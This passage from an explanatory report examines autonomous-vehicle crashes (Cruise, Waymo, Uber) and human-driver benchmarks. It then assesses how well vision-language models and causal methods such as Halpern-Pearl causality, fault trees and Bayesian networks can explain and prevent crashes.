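The dragging in San Francisco is a stronger case for causal modelling. The car had recently tracked a person nearby, hit something, and could no longer locate her. One obvious explanation was that she was under the car. A model of where people can end up after an impact would have assigned this some probability, and even a small one should have kept the car still. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

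A simple rule would also have prevented the dragging: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays put until someone has looked. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles to change what they did after a collision. NHTSA (2025) quotes the company as saying that a car with the update would have remained stationary in this crash. A rule like this can be safer than a causal model that relies on faulty perception, because a model that was confident the impact was on the side might also conclude that pulling over was safe.

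It is less clear whether a causal model would have prevented the car from hitting her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that there were several warning signs, including a pedestrian stuck in traffic and then a collision a few feet away. Koopman seems right about what matters for safety. Nobody could have predicted exactly where the Nissan would throw her, but the car only needed to slow down after recognising that someone hit in the next lane might end up in its own lane.

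A causal model in the car would not have made Uber supervise its operators or made Cruise tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It would also have done little to reduce the harm from Uber's braking delay, unless it had detected the danger before the delay began.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, went round the front of it and ran into the road. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12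 metres earlier.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that, according to a Waymo blog post, the car detected the girl and slowed down. Waymo said the car was travelling at less than 6 mph when it hit her and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The difference of 8 mph corresponds to a small difference in reaction time. If both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human who starts braking about a quarter of a second later than the computer hits the child at 14 mph instead of 6. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster to a child who appears from between two cars.

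The claim does not establish whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each metre. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that braked equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² is only 225. The modelled human driver slowed only from 17 mph to 14 mph, a fall of 17² − 14² = 93. With the same braking, that driver would have hit her at about 5 mph after approaching at 11 mph. These calculations depend on the company's figures and ignore how far she would have moved in the meantime.

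NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, with children around. In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, the agency asked the company to identify the causes of the incident, explain the decisions that led to the collision and supply any related simulations. By September 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause. Neither agency has endorsed Waymo's comparison, so it remains the company's own estimate.

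### How companies simulate a human driver

A simulation like Waymo's usually begins with a reconstruction of everyone's movements from the car's sensor data. The researchers identify when the conflict began, for example when a child came into view. From that point on, they replace the automated system with a model of a human driver, calculate when that driver would have braked or swerved, and work out whether the car would still have collided and at what speed. In structural causal model terms, they keep the circumstances of the actual event and change only the rule that controls one car.

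Waymo's established model is called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In June 2026, Waymo announced a newer model, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Both build on predictive processing, the theory that people constantly predict what will happen next and respond when events surprise them.

The result of such a comparison depends on several assumptions:

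- The modelled driver is always sober and attentive. No real driver is, so this makes the benchmark harder to beat than an average person would be.
- With NIEON, the modelled driver starts with the automated car's speed and position. The comparison therefore covers reactions to danger but not the caution that might have prevented it, which is what NHTSA is asking about in Santa Monica.
- Other people's behaviour has to come from somewhere. If the simulation replays their recorded movements, it leaves out how they would have reacted to a car that braked earlier or later.

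Researchers have also tested Waymo's system against NIEON, the modelled human driver, in reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 simulated conflicts where a driver had to respond to someone else's action, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. This is a small difference in a small sample. The test also covers only conflicts that had already begun, so it does not measure how often each driver would get into one.

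Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash accounted for uncertainty better than a single figure such as 14 mph does. Nobody knew exactly how Herzberg would have kept walking, so Volvo simulated 20 possibilities and reported how many ended in a collision.

### A software fix that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over software that could cause its cars to pass such buses. It told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November.

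In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The earlier recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*.

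If most of the incidents came after the update, the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have made incidents less common. To find out, one would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how thoroughly people reported incidents, both before and after the update. NHTSA has not published even the total number of incidents. It also has not determined whether the software missed the signals, misjudged the situation or followed a bad rule, so it is too early to attribute these incidents to poor causal understanding.

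Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports another Waymo recall, after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Like the school bus recall, it involves situations where people have temporarily changed how traffic should move, and a system that relies on the usual pattern could easily make mistakes there. But human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed roads, and these reports do not show whether they do so more or less often than automated vehicles.

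### Crash rates and human benchmarks

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles, and human drivers had 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

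These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 203. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would probably be between 60 and 76 per cent. Another source of error is that automated vehicle companies have to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while the human figures come from police records. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They put only 22 per cent in the "yes" or "maybe" category. If they should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still be 37 per cent below the human one.

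The reduction also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists it as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. The overall figure may therefore be a poor guide to how the cars would do in a new city.

Someone deciding whether to allow more robotaxis needs to know how many crashes there would be if Waymo's system drove the miles that people drive now, which is a question about an intervention. Differences in when and where they drive could confound a comparison between Waymo's system and human drivers. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a repost of an article from Waymo, contrasts a motorway commute on a Tuesday morning with a drive past busy bars at 2 a.m. on a weekend, and describes two new studies that aim to account for time and location.

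One IIHS result is a reason to take confounding seriously. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often. Waymo's cars may be easier to follow because they brake earlier or more smoothly. They may also drive in easier conditions, or the two sets of records may still not be fully comparable. But neither easier conditions nor differences in the records would easily explain a 91 per cent drop, so the system itself probably prevents many crashes.

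Waymo's own figures for severe crashes are even better. In early 2026, its safety page showed 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's more recent figure. The early 2026 page listed a reduction of 100 per cent for Los Angeles and Austin because Waymo's cars had not yet had such a crash in either city. These crashes are so rare that a single one could change a city's figure considerably.

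Deaths are rarer still. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a better than even chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below the national average. If its true rate were only 20 per cent lower, showing that it was lower would take several billion miles. The national average is also a rough benchmark for robotaxis, because it includes fast rural roads where they seldom drive.

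A low crash rate does not show that a system understands causes. Without a human driver who might drink or look at a phone, a car that keeps to the speed limit would avoid many ordinary crashes even if it had a poor model of unusual ones. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's chief executive called it an extremely rare event and cited the fleet's overall safety record as a reason to keep the cars on the road. Even if that record was as good as he believed, a car with the same software would probably have made the same mistake the next time a pedestrian ended up under it.

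## Can AI systems work out why a crash happened?

Vision-language models can often identify which road user people would blame for a crash on video, but there is much less evidence that they can work out what caused it. Most tests cover fault rather than cause, and a model can sometimes guess who was at fault from the type of crash or even from the wording of the answer options.

### Two cars and one cyclist

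An investigator who asks why a crash happened wants to know which events caused that particular crash. The simplest method is the but-for test, which courts also use. It counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the wet-road example, the car's speed was a cause because the car would have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose two cars run a red light from opposite directions and hit a cyclist at the same moment, and either car alone would have injured him just as badly. If either driver had stopped, the other would still have caused the injury. The test therefore implies that neither driver caused it, which is absurd.

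Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test using structural causal models. The model here has three variables: whether the first car runs the light, whether the second does, and whether the cyclist is injured, which happens if either car runs it. In the latest version of their definition, which Halpern published in 2015, the check has three steps:

1. Confirm that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
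2. Change the suspected cause, while keeping some of the other facts, or none of them, as they actually were. For at least one choice of facts to keep, the outcome must no longer happen.
3. Make sure that the suspected cause contains nothing superfluous, meaning that step 2 would fail if any part were left out.

The first driver's action fails step 2 by itself, because the second car would still hit the cyclist if the first driver stopped. The cyclist would be unhurt if both drivers stopped, but not if only one did, so the two actions together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions count each driver's action as a separate cause. Under certain conditions, they allow an investigator to suppose that the second car had stopped, in which case the first driver's choice decides whether the cyclist is hurt.

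Keeping facts fixed matters more if the first car arrives half a second earlier and knocks the cyclist out of the second car's path. Under the but-for test, the first driver again did not cause the injury, because the second car would have hit the cyclist anyway. But the second car never actually touched him. If we keep that fact fixed and take away the first car, nobody is hurt, so the first driver caused the injury. The second driver did not, because the first collision would have happened whatever he did.

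Anyone who applies this definition has to supply the variables and the rules that connect them. If an investigator leaves out the fact that the second car never touched the cyclist, the first driver no longer counts as the sole cause. Many things also count as causes under this definition, including the cyclist's decision to ride to work that day, so choosing which ones deserve attention requires some other criterion.

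### Cause, fault and prevention

According to the Beijing Daily's *司机拿AI回答挑战交警判罚* (2026), a video shows a car in China braking sharply and the car behind running into it. The driver behind challenged the police with an AI model's answer that the car in front was at fault, but the officer at the scene held the driver behind fully responsible.

Both drivers' actions probably caused the collision, since it would not have happened without the sharp braking or with a longer gap between the cars. Fault depends on what the law requires of each driver, and it usually requires the one behind to leave enough room to stop. Whoever is at fault, automatic emergency braking might prevent more of these crashes than punishing either driver would.

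| | Cause | Fault | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Would this crash have happened otherwise? | Who broke a duty, and how seriously? | Which change would avert the most crashes like this? |
| Kind of question | Counterfactual, about one past event | Legal, about rules and conduct | Intervention, about many future events |
| A possible answer here | The sharp braking and the short gap | The driver behind | Automatic emergency braking |

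The material that developers use to train AI systems can easily mix cause with fault. *MAVEN* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models write questions and answers about crash videos. In one sample answer, the root cause of a collision is a silver sedan's illegal left turn across double solid white lines, into the path of an SUV. The turn passes the but-for test. Its illegality matters for deciding fault but doesn't pass the test, because the same turn across broken lines would have led to the same crash.

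Some datasets do keep these questions apart. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-AU, a large collection of dashcam crashes that labels the reason for an accident separately from advice on preventing it. Fewer datasets label what would have happened otherwise. Oh and Lee found no such labels in the existing accident datasets they compared with their own. Those existing datasets mostly test whether a model recognises what is in the scene.

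### What models get right on crash video

NEC Labs America's *CAViAR Asks Whether AI Can Tell Who Caused an Automotive Collision* (2026) describes a test set of 2,249 dashcam videos of real collisions and near misses. People labelled the driving conditions, the type of accident and the sequence of events. They also recorded who appeared to be at fault, who was affected and what kind of traffic rule somebody appeared to have broken. These labels yield 20,108 questions with answers. Traffic laws differ between countries, so the rule labels use eleven categories of behaviour visible on video, such as failing to yield or following too closely.

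NEC's researchers compared CAViAR with 14 earlier accident datasets and found that none labelled fault or which rule was broken. But *CADD* (Shen and Wu, 2025) had already connected dashcam footage to Chinese traffic statutes, so CAViAR is not the first dataset to cover legal responsibility.

*CAViAR* (Garg, Chen et al., 2026) tested several vision-language models, including Cosmos-Reason2, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The models judged the lighting almost perfectly, but on weather and road conditions they did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. All of them did much worse on accident type and responsibility than on their best perception task. Garg and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and reasoning. But a model that can't tell whether the road is wet is failing at perception, so some of the mistakes about responsibility may come from misperceiving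 the scene.

*CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used footage from fixed roadside cameras instead. Its benchmark has 250 videos and about 13,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. An AI model drafted a description of each crash, and trained annotators corrected the drafts, substantially changing nearly 90 per cent of them. AI models then wrote the questions from the corrected descriptions. The researchers tested six small open models as released, then retested two of them after further training on 60 per cent of the videos. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the question types. The human score comes from the majority vote of three experts.

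| Question type | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was involved | 58.1 | 51.9 | 63.2 | 94.7 |
| How the collision happened | 61.1 | 55.4 | 68.7 | 93.8 |
| Who or what was at fault | 71.3 | 66.7 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
| The order of events | 85.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 94.8 |
| Resisting false or unanswerable questions | 82.2 | 73.3 | 97.8 | 99.2 |

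The trained model was better at identifying who or what was at fault than who was involved or how the vehicles collided. An investigator would normally need to know the last two before assigning fault. The model also received only a few still frames from each clip, and some clips last more than a minute, so Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the crash could fall between two frames. A model that has missed the impact can still answer the fault question correctly if it recognises a familiar situation, and they suggest that fault became easier to identify after training partly because the same causes recur across the examples.

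The gain on fault is also less certain than it appears, because the improvement from 66.7 to 83.9 per cent amounts to roughly 15 more correct answers out of about 87. InternVL3's lead among the untrained models may be partly due to a larger InternVL3 model having written the original questions.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could apply the but-for test. Gan and colleagues removed questions about speed, because roadside footage does not show it reliably. In the wet-road example, a difference of 1 metre per second determined whether the car could stop in time. A person watching a video of that crash could see that the car did not stop in time, but probably could not tell whether a slightly slower car would have.

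### Is the model just blaming the usual suspect?

Suppose a test contains 100 rear-end crashes, and the driver behind is at fault in 90 of them. A program that always blames the driver behind scores 90 per cent without using any information about the individual crashes. Researchers can report this score alongside the model's. They can also report balanced accuracy, which scores the cases with each correct answer separately and then averages those scores. The program gets 100 per cent of the cases where the driver behind is at fault and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. Garg and colleagues used both methods. Gan and colleagues do not report what such a program would score on CrashSight.

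The wording of a question can also give away the answer. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*. They gave four open vision-language models the questions from four tests on crash video, first without the video and then with it. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
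| MM-AU | 20.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0 | 46.9 | 62.6 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0 | 30.9 | 42.7 |
| AccidentBench | 25.2 | 30.0 | 33.1 |

On MM-AU, the models did better when they could not see the crash, and giving one of them more frames made it do even worse. This is partly because MM-AU's answers are repetitive, with one sentence pattern being the right answer 234 times. SUTD-TrafficQA seems the soundest of the four tests, because the models were only slightly better than chance without the video and gained about 12 points with it.

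Korkut and colleagues then removed the questions that models could answer confidently from text and those where the video did not help. This cut MM-AU from 2,453 questions to 836. On the remaining questions, a model not used in the selection scored 30.4 per cent without the video and 37.8 per cent with it. The filtered test is better, but the model still beat guessing by 10 points without the video.

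CrashSight would benefit from a test in which models answer the questions without seeing the video, which would be easy to run. Gan and colleagues had an AI model write the wrong options, and these may be easier to spot than they look. The "cannot be determined" questions are a particular worry because a model could learn that this is usually the right choice for questions about alcohol or phone use, whatever the video shows.

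Neither control detects a shortcut that uses the video. A model might identify the type of crash and blame the driver who is usually at fault, such as the driver behind in a rear-end collision or the driver turning left across traffic. It would need the video to do this, and it could do well even on balanced accuracy, since the driver usually at fault differs between types of crash. To detect this shortcut, testers need crashes of the same type with different explanations, such as a rear-end collision in which the car in front reversed into the one behind.

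In *CCTVBench*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues come close to this design. They pair each real accident video with an almost identical AI-generated one in which events turn out differently. They also write two yes-or-no questions that can't both have the answer yes. A consistent model should answer yes to only one of the four combinations of video and question. A model that ignores the video fails because it gives the same answers to both versions. Random answers would produce the right pattern one time in 16.

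This is a much stricter test than a single multiple-choice question, but if every altered video comes from a generator and every original from a camera, a model could learn to tell them apart by their appearance. Editing both videos would help prevent this. Oh and Lee did something similar in their masking experiment when they hid irrelevant objects as well as the cause of the accident.

Testing on new kinds of footage is another useful check. Zhang and colleagues trained Cosmos-Reason2 on AI-written questions about roadside videos. Its score rose by 38.8 points on a private test of roadside footage, but by only 10.7 points on AccidentBench's dashcam videos. The change of camera angle may explain the smaller gain, or the model may have partly learned what answers to the private test usually look like.

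### Dividing the responsibility

Some crashes have more than one responsible party, so researchers have begun to test whether models can divide the blame. In *AITP*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) labelled 6,254 existing videos, including 2,000 of normal driving. Three trained annotators separately judged whether each video showed one party mainly responsible, two parties equally responsible, or no accident. They consulted traffic safety specialists to settle disagreements.

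Zhou and Zhang trained a model first on normal driving, then on detecting accidents, then on explaining them, and finally on assigning responsibility. They compared it with four general-purpose models of broadly similar size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about responsibility.

| Model | Accident videos | Normal videos |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 6.4 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7.6 | 98.5 |
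| Qwen3-VL | 19.0 | 99.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.8 | 98.0 |
| AITP (trained) | 72.2 | 81.2 |

The general-purpose models mostly answered that there had been no accident, which explains the scores in both columns. Their low scores are evidence that they missed the crash, but little evidence about whether they could have assigned the blame. The trained model detected far more accidents but also reported some that had not happened. Zhou and Zhang consider this trade-off acceptable, but it would not suit an insurer that receives many clips of near misses.

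The model's score of 72 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often "one party is mainly responsible" was the right answer. If it was right for most accidents, a model could score well by detecting a collision and blaming the most likely party. When the researchers gave the model relevant passages of traffic law, its accuracy on accident videos rose by only half a point, which fits this explanation. Either the model had already learned the rules in training, or it was not relying much on them.

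Models that were better at assigning responsibility for a crash also did not always get higher grades for explaining it. On most of the same accident videos, the researchers asked the models for the cause and had another AI model grade the explanations. Gemma, which was right about responsibility in fewer than 8 per cent of accidents, got a slightly higher grade for its explanations than the trained model did (0.59 against 0.55). Gemma also did better at suggesting how to prevent the accident. Asking for the cause reveals that there was an accident, and a fluent account of a typical crash may then be enough to get a good grade from an AI model. Other measures, which compare the wording with a reference answer, favoured the trained model.

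Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models to divide responsibility for a crash by percentage, such as 60 per cent for a pedestrian and 40 per cent for the driver with the dashcam. GPT-5, which is no longer a current model, correctly identified the party with the most responsibility in 89.0 per cent of cases and came within 10 percentage points of the driver's labelled share in 79.1 per cent. After training on similar examples, Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, identified the right party in 96.7 per cent of cases and matched the labelled share exactly in 79.1 per cent.

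A language model wrote the labels, so these figures measure agreement with another AI model. Real investigators would not usually agree on the exact percentage this often. The small model had probably learned patterns in the labelling model's output, and Tamura and Shin attribute the exact matches to values that were common in training. In one of their examples, a motorcycle slows abruptly and the car behind fails to brake enough. The label and the trained model both put the car at fault, while GPT-5 put the motorcyclist at fault. The label matched the party usually at fault in such crashes, so we can't tell from this case which method the trained model used.

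Percentages of blame also do not follow from causation alone. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring a person's causal responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed before that person's action becomes decisive. Each driver who ran the red light gets 1/2, because their action would be decisive only if the other driver had stopped. In the rear-end crash, each action was decisive without any other change, so the motorcyclist and the driver each get 1, which adds up to 200 per cent. To turn these scores into a split such as 30 and 70, someone has to judge how far each person fell short of what others could expect. Tamura and Shin accept that their labels do not clearly separate causal contribution from legal responsibility.

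### When the report already names the cause

Most investigations leave a written record, and language models are better at reading than at watching video. But an accident report used to test a model may already contain the answer, because aviation and industrial reports usually set out the facts and then the investigators' conclusions. A model that finds the stated cause has not worked out why the accident happened, although this clerical work is useful, particularly across thousands of reports.

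Tamura and Shin's experiment suggests how much a stated cause can help. In the main version, GPT-5 received still frames and MM-AU's written notes, which describe the scene, the cause of the accident and how to prevent it. When the researchers gave it only the description of the scene, its accuracy at naming the main party fell from 89.0 to 62.6 per cent. The trained model's accuracy fell further, from 96.7 to 59.3 per cent. Always blaming the driver with the dashcam would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

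Tamura and Shin conclude that the frames contain information that text cannot replace. But the second version removed both the frames and the notes on causes, so either could explain the drop. Testing this would require removing them separately. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 91 cases, which would put the margin of error around 62.6% at about 10 points either way. GPT-5 may therefore have done only slightly better than a fixed guess without the frames or notes.

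*Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents a system for deciding legal responsibility for crashes, which has a similar weakness as a test of causal reasoning. One part describes a dashcam video in words. Another combines this description with MM-AU's human-written notes, and three copies of a language model with different instructions then settle on who is responsible and which Chinese statutes apply. If the video description and the notes disagree about a key fact, such as who made which manoeuvre, the system follows the notes. This is sensible for reaching a correct verdict, because the notes are more reliable, but it means that people have already done much of the work of finding the cause. The system mainly has to match the facts to the law.

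Models can also miss facts that a report states plainly. *Automating Crash Diagram Generation Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Janus-4o could draw crashes at multi-lane roundabouts from 79 crash reports. The models often put the point of impact in the wrong place or left out some of the damage. All three models are old, and drawing is harder for a language model than answering in words. Still, the point of impact can help show which car entered the other's lane, so an error there could reverse the explanation of the crash.

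A fairer test would give the model the evidence without the findings, then compare its answer with the investigators'. For the Tempe crash, the model would get the car's log, the road measurements and the description of the software, but not the NTSB's conclusions. A good model might identify the effect of the changing labels and calculate what earlier braking would have achieved. But those records would not show how Uber supervised its operators. Investigators learned this by looking beyond the car, and a model that can only read the file it is given would have to identify that something was missing and request it.

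## What would a causal model need before it could guide safety decisions?

Explaining a crash protects other people only if it leads to a change that prevents future crashes. To choose that change, engineers need a causal model that can predict what would happen under conditions nobody has recorded. Simple physics is enough to model braking, but modelling a pedestrian's behaviour or a car's perception is much harder. So is making sure that the car acts on the model's predictions.

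### A pedestrian ten metres ahead

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 10 metres in front of a car and stands still. The car keeps its speed for a short delay, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The braking rule from the Santa Monica calculation then gives the impact speed:

impact speed² = speed² − 2 × 7 × (10 − speed × delay)

At 12 metres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 3.6 metres before it starts to brake and has 6.4 metres left. The square of its speed falls from 144 to 54.4, so it hits her at about 7.4 metres per second.

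Estimating her injuries requires crash data. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit someone aged 16 or over. For an average vehicle and an average pedestrian in their data, the formula for an impact at v kilometres per hour is:

chance of death = 1 / (1 + e<sup>3.280 − 0.123 × (v − 42.79)</sup>)

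The table applies this formula, and a similar one for serious injury, to four versions of the example.

| Speed and delay | Impact speed (m/s) | Impact speed (km/h) | Serious injury or death (%) | Death (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s, 0.3 s | 7.4 | 27 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 12 m/s, no delay | 2.0 | 7 | 2 | under 0.1 |
| 10 m/s, 0.3 s | 1.4 | 5 | 2 | under 0.1 |
| 12 m/s, 1 s | 12 (unbraked) | 43 | 40 | 4 |

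The impact speeds can be calculated without crash records, and they are enough to rank the options as long as faster impacts are worse. Slowing to 10 metres per second before she appears helps slightly more than removing the delay, because even with no delay the car needs 10.3 metres to stop from 12 metres per second. On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the impacts that follow braking are faster, but the order of the options is the same.

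The injury figures are less certain. There is good physical reason to think that impact speed causes injury, but hood height also matters. At about 43 km/h, the chance of serious injury or death is 29 per cent with the hood height of a typical car and 60 per cent with that of a typical pickup truck. The data also left out children, so the curve does not apply to a child who runs after a ball. Impacts below 5 km/h were left out too, so the figures for the gentlest impacts are rough.

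The main thing missing from the example is the pedestrian's reaction. The car reaches her after 0.96 seconds if it starts at 12 metres per second, and after 1.53 seconds if it starts at 10. If she kept walking at 1.4 metres per second, she would cover another 0.8 metres in the extra time, perhaps enough to get out of the car's path. The equation can't rank sounding the horn against staying silent, because it doesn't include how she would react to the horn, and she might jump back or freeze.

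*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) includes such reactions in a method for ranking a car's possible paths. A function takes the car's path and a scenario, and returns the path that the pedestrian would follow. In one scenario, a pedestrian enters the road whatever the car does. One of the car's options is to keep driving at 15 metres per second but move a metre sideways, to leave room in case somebody steps out. The function correctly allows the pedestrian's path to depend on the car's, but someone still has to find out how people really react.

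### Seven requirements

The braking equation meets some of the requirements for guiding a decision, but not all of them.

1. The model has to include the variables that affect the choice. Speed, distance, grip and delay are enough to compare approach speeds. A model for deciding whether to sound the horn would also have to represent whether the pedestrian has seen the car. A badly chosen variable can do harm, like the label that kept changing in Uber's software while Elaine Herzberg simply kept walking.
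2. Someone has to justify the graph, including any arrows it leaves out. Records alone can't settle this, as with the useless and useful drugs, so the justification has to come partly from physics, experiments or expert knowledge.
3. The mechanisms have to hold outside the training data. The braking equation works at speeds nobody has recorded, but a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared is wrong on ice. Builders of a model should say where each mechanism applies.
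4. The data and assumptions have to identify the answer, or the model should give honest bounds. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for simulated crashes. It tests whether a reference driver could have avoided each crash by changing speed along the car's recorded path. If so, the crash was preventable. If not, swerving might still have prevented it. The paper therefore treats its count of preventable crashes as a lower bound, and lists the further assumptions that would make it exact.
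5. The uncertainty has to be explicit. If the road might allow any braking rate from 4 to 7 metres per second squared, the car would hit the pedestrian at 7.4 to 9.6 metres per second from 12, and at 1.4 to 6.6 from 10. These ranges don't overlap, so uncertainty about grip does not affect the choice between the two speeds.
6. The answer has to arrive in time. At 12 metres per second, the car covers the 10 metres in 0.83 seconds. A computer can solve the braking equation almost instantly. *CausalDrive* (2026) presents a video simulator that generates 12.4 frames per second on one data-centre chip, which is about ten times as fast as earlier simulators of its kind. Even so, ten frames would take 0.8 seconds, during which the car would travel 9.7 metres.
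7. The answer has to change what the car does. A planner that scores each path and picks the best has this link by design, whether or not the score includes a penalty for harm. A driving model that writes a reason and plans a path may not, as the tests that replaced the written reason suggest.

### Six approaches

Safety engineers and AI researchers have developed several ways to model the causes of accidents. The table lists what each one needs and its main weakness.

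| Approach | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The combinations of faults that lead to a failure, and how often each fault occurs | When faults share a cause |
| Causal Bayesian network | A graph of causes, and data for each probability | When the graph is wrong |
| STAMP and STPA | A diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they get | When a decision depends on probabilities |
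| Safety envelope | Limits on how other people move and how well the car brakes | When someone exceeds the limits |
| Learned simulator | Video of many actions, with good and bad outcomes | When the videos leave out some outcomes |
| Causal representation learning | Data that meet strict assumptions | When real data do not meet them |

### Faults that share a cause

A fault tree starts from a failure, such as not detecting a pedestrian, and works back through "and" and "or" gates to the basic faults that could produce it. Engineers usually assume that the basic faults are independent when they calculate the probability of the failure.

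Suppose a car has two sensors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy traffic, where the car meets a tenth of the pedestrians and each sensor independently misses 1 in 10. Each sensor still misses 1 in 100 overall, but both now miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 1,000. A fault tree that assumed the misses were independent overall would understate the rate of these double misses by a factor of ten.

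*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses fault trees for early estimates of risk, together with event trees, which work forward from a failure to its consequences. It also uses Bayesian networks, which can represent faults that depend on one another. The framework relies partly on redundancy, such as a second sensor. According to the paper, this works best when the uncertainties are independent.

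*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the fault tree with a causal graph, in which one condition can affect several parts of a system. The paper favors having experts draw the graph and estimating its probabilities from data.

One of their examples, with made-up probabilities, is a camera that misses 5.5 per cent of all objects but only 4.76 per cent of brightly lit ones. Bright light is more common on sunny days, when objects are easier to detect in any light. If every object were brightly lit whatever the weather, the camera would miss 5.85 per cent. An engineer who trusted the correlation might add software to brighten the images, which would slightly raise the share of missed objects, to 5.66 per cent. An engineer who used the causal figures would aim for medium brightness, which would slightly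 lower it, to 5.39 per cent.

Gansch and colleagues' larger example has two sensors. Based on the correlation alone, preventing other objects from blocking the view would cut missed detections by a factor of 2.5. In the causal model, the factor is 2.0, because heavy traffic and small objects make blocked views more likely and also cause misses in other ways. About 82 per cent of the effect of heavy traffic runs through the second sensor alone, so improving that sensor would reduce the effect of traffic more than handling blocked views better would. These numbers are also illustrative, and Gansch and colleagues say the method still needs testing on data from a real system.

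Other researchers are adapting fault trees to explain individual failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which was used in the example of the two cars and the cyclist.

### Accidents without a broken part

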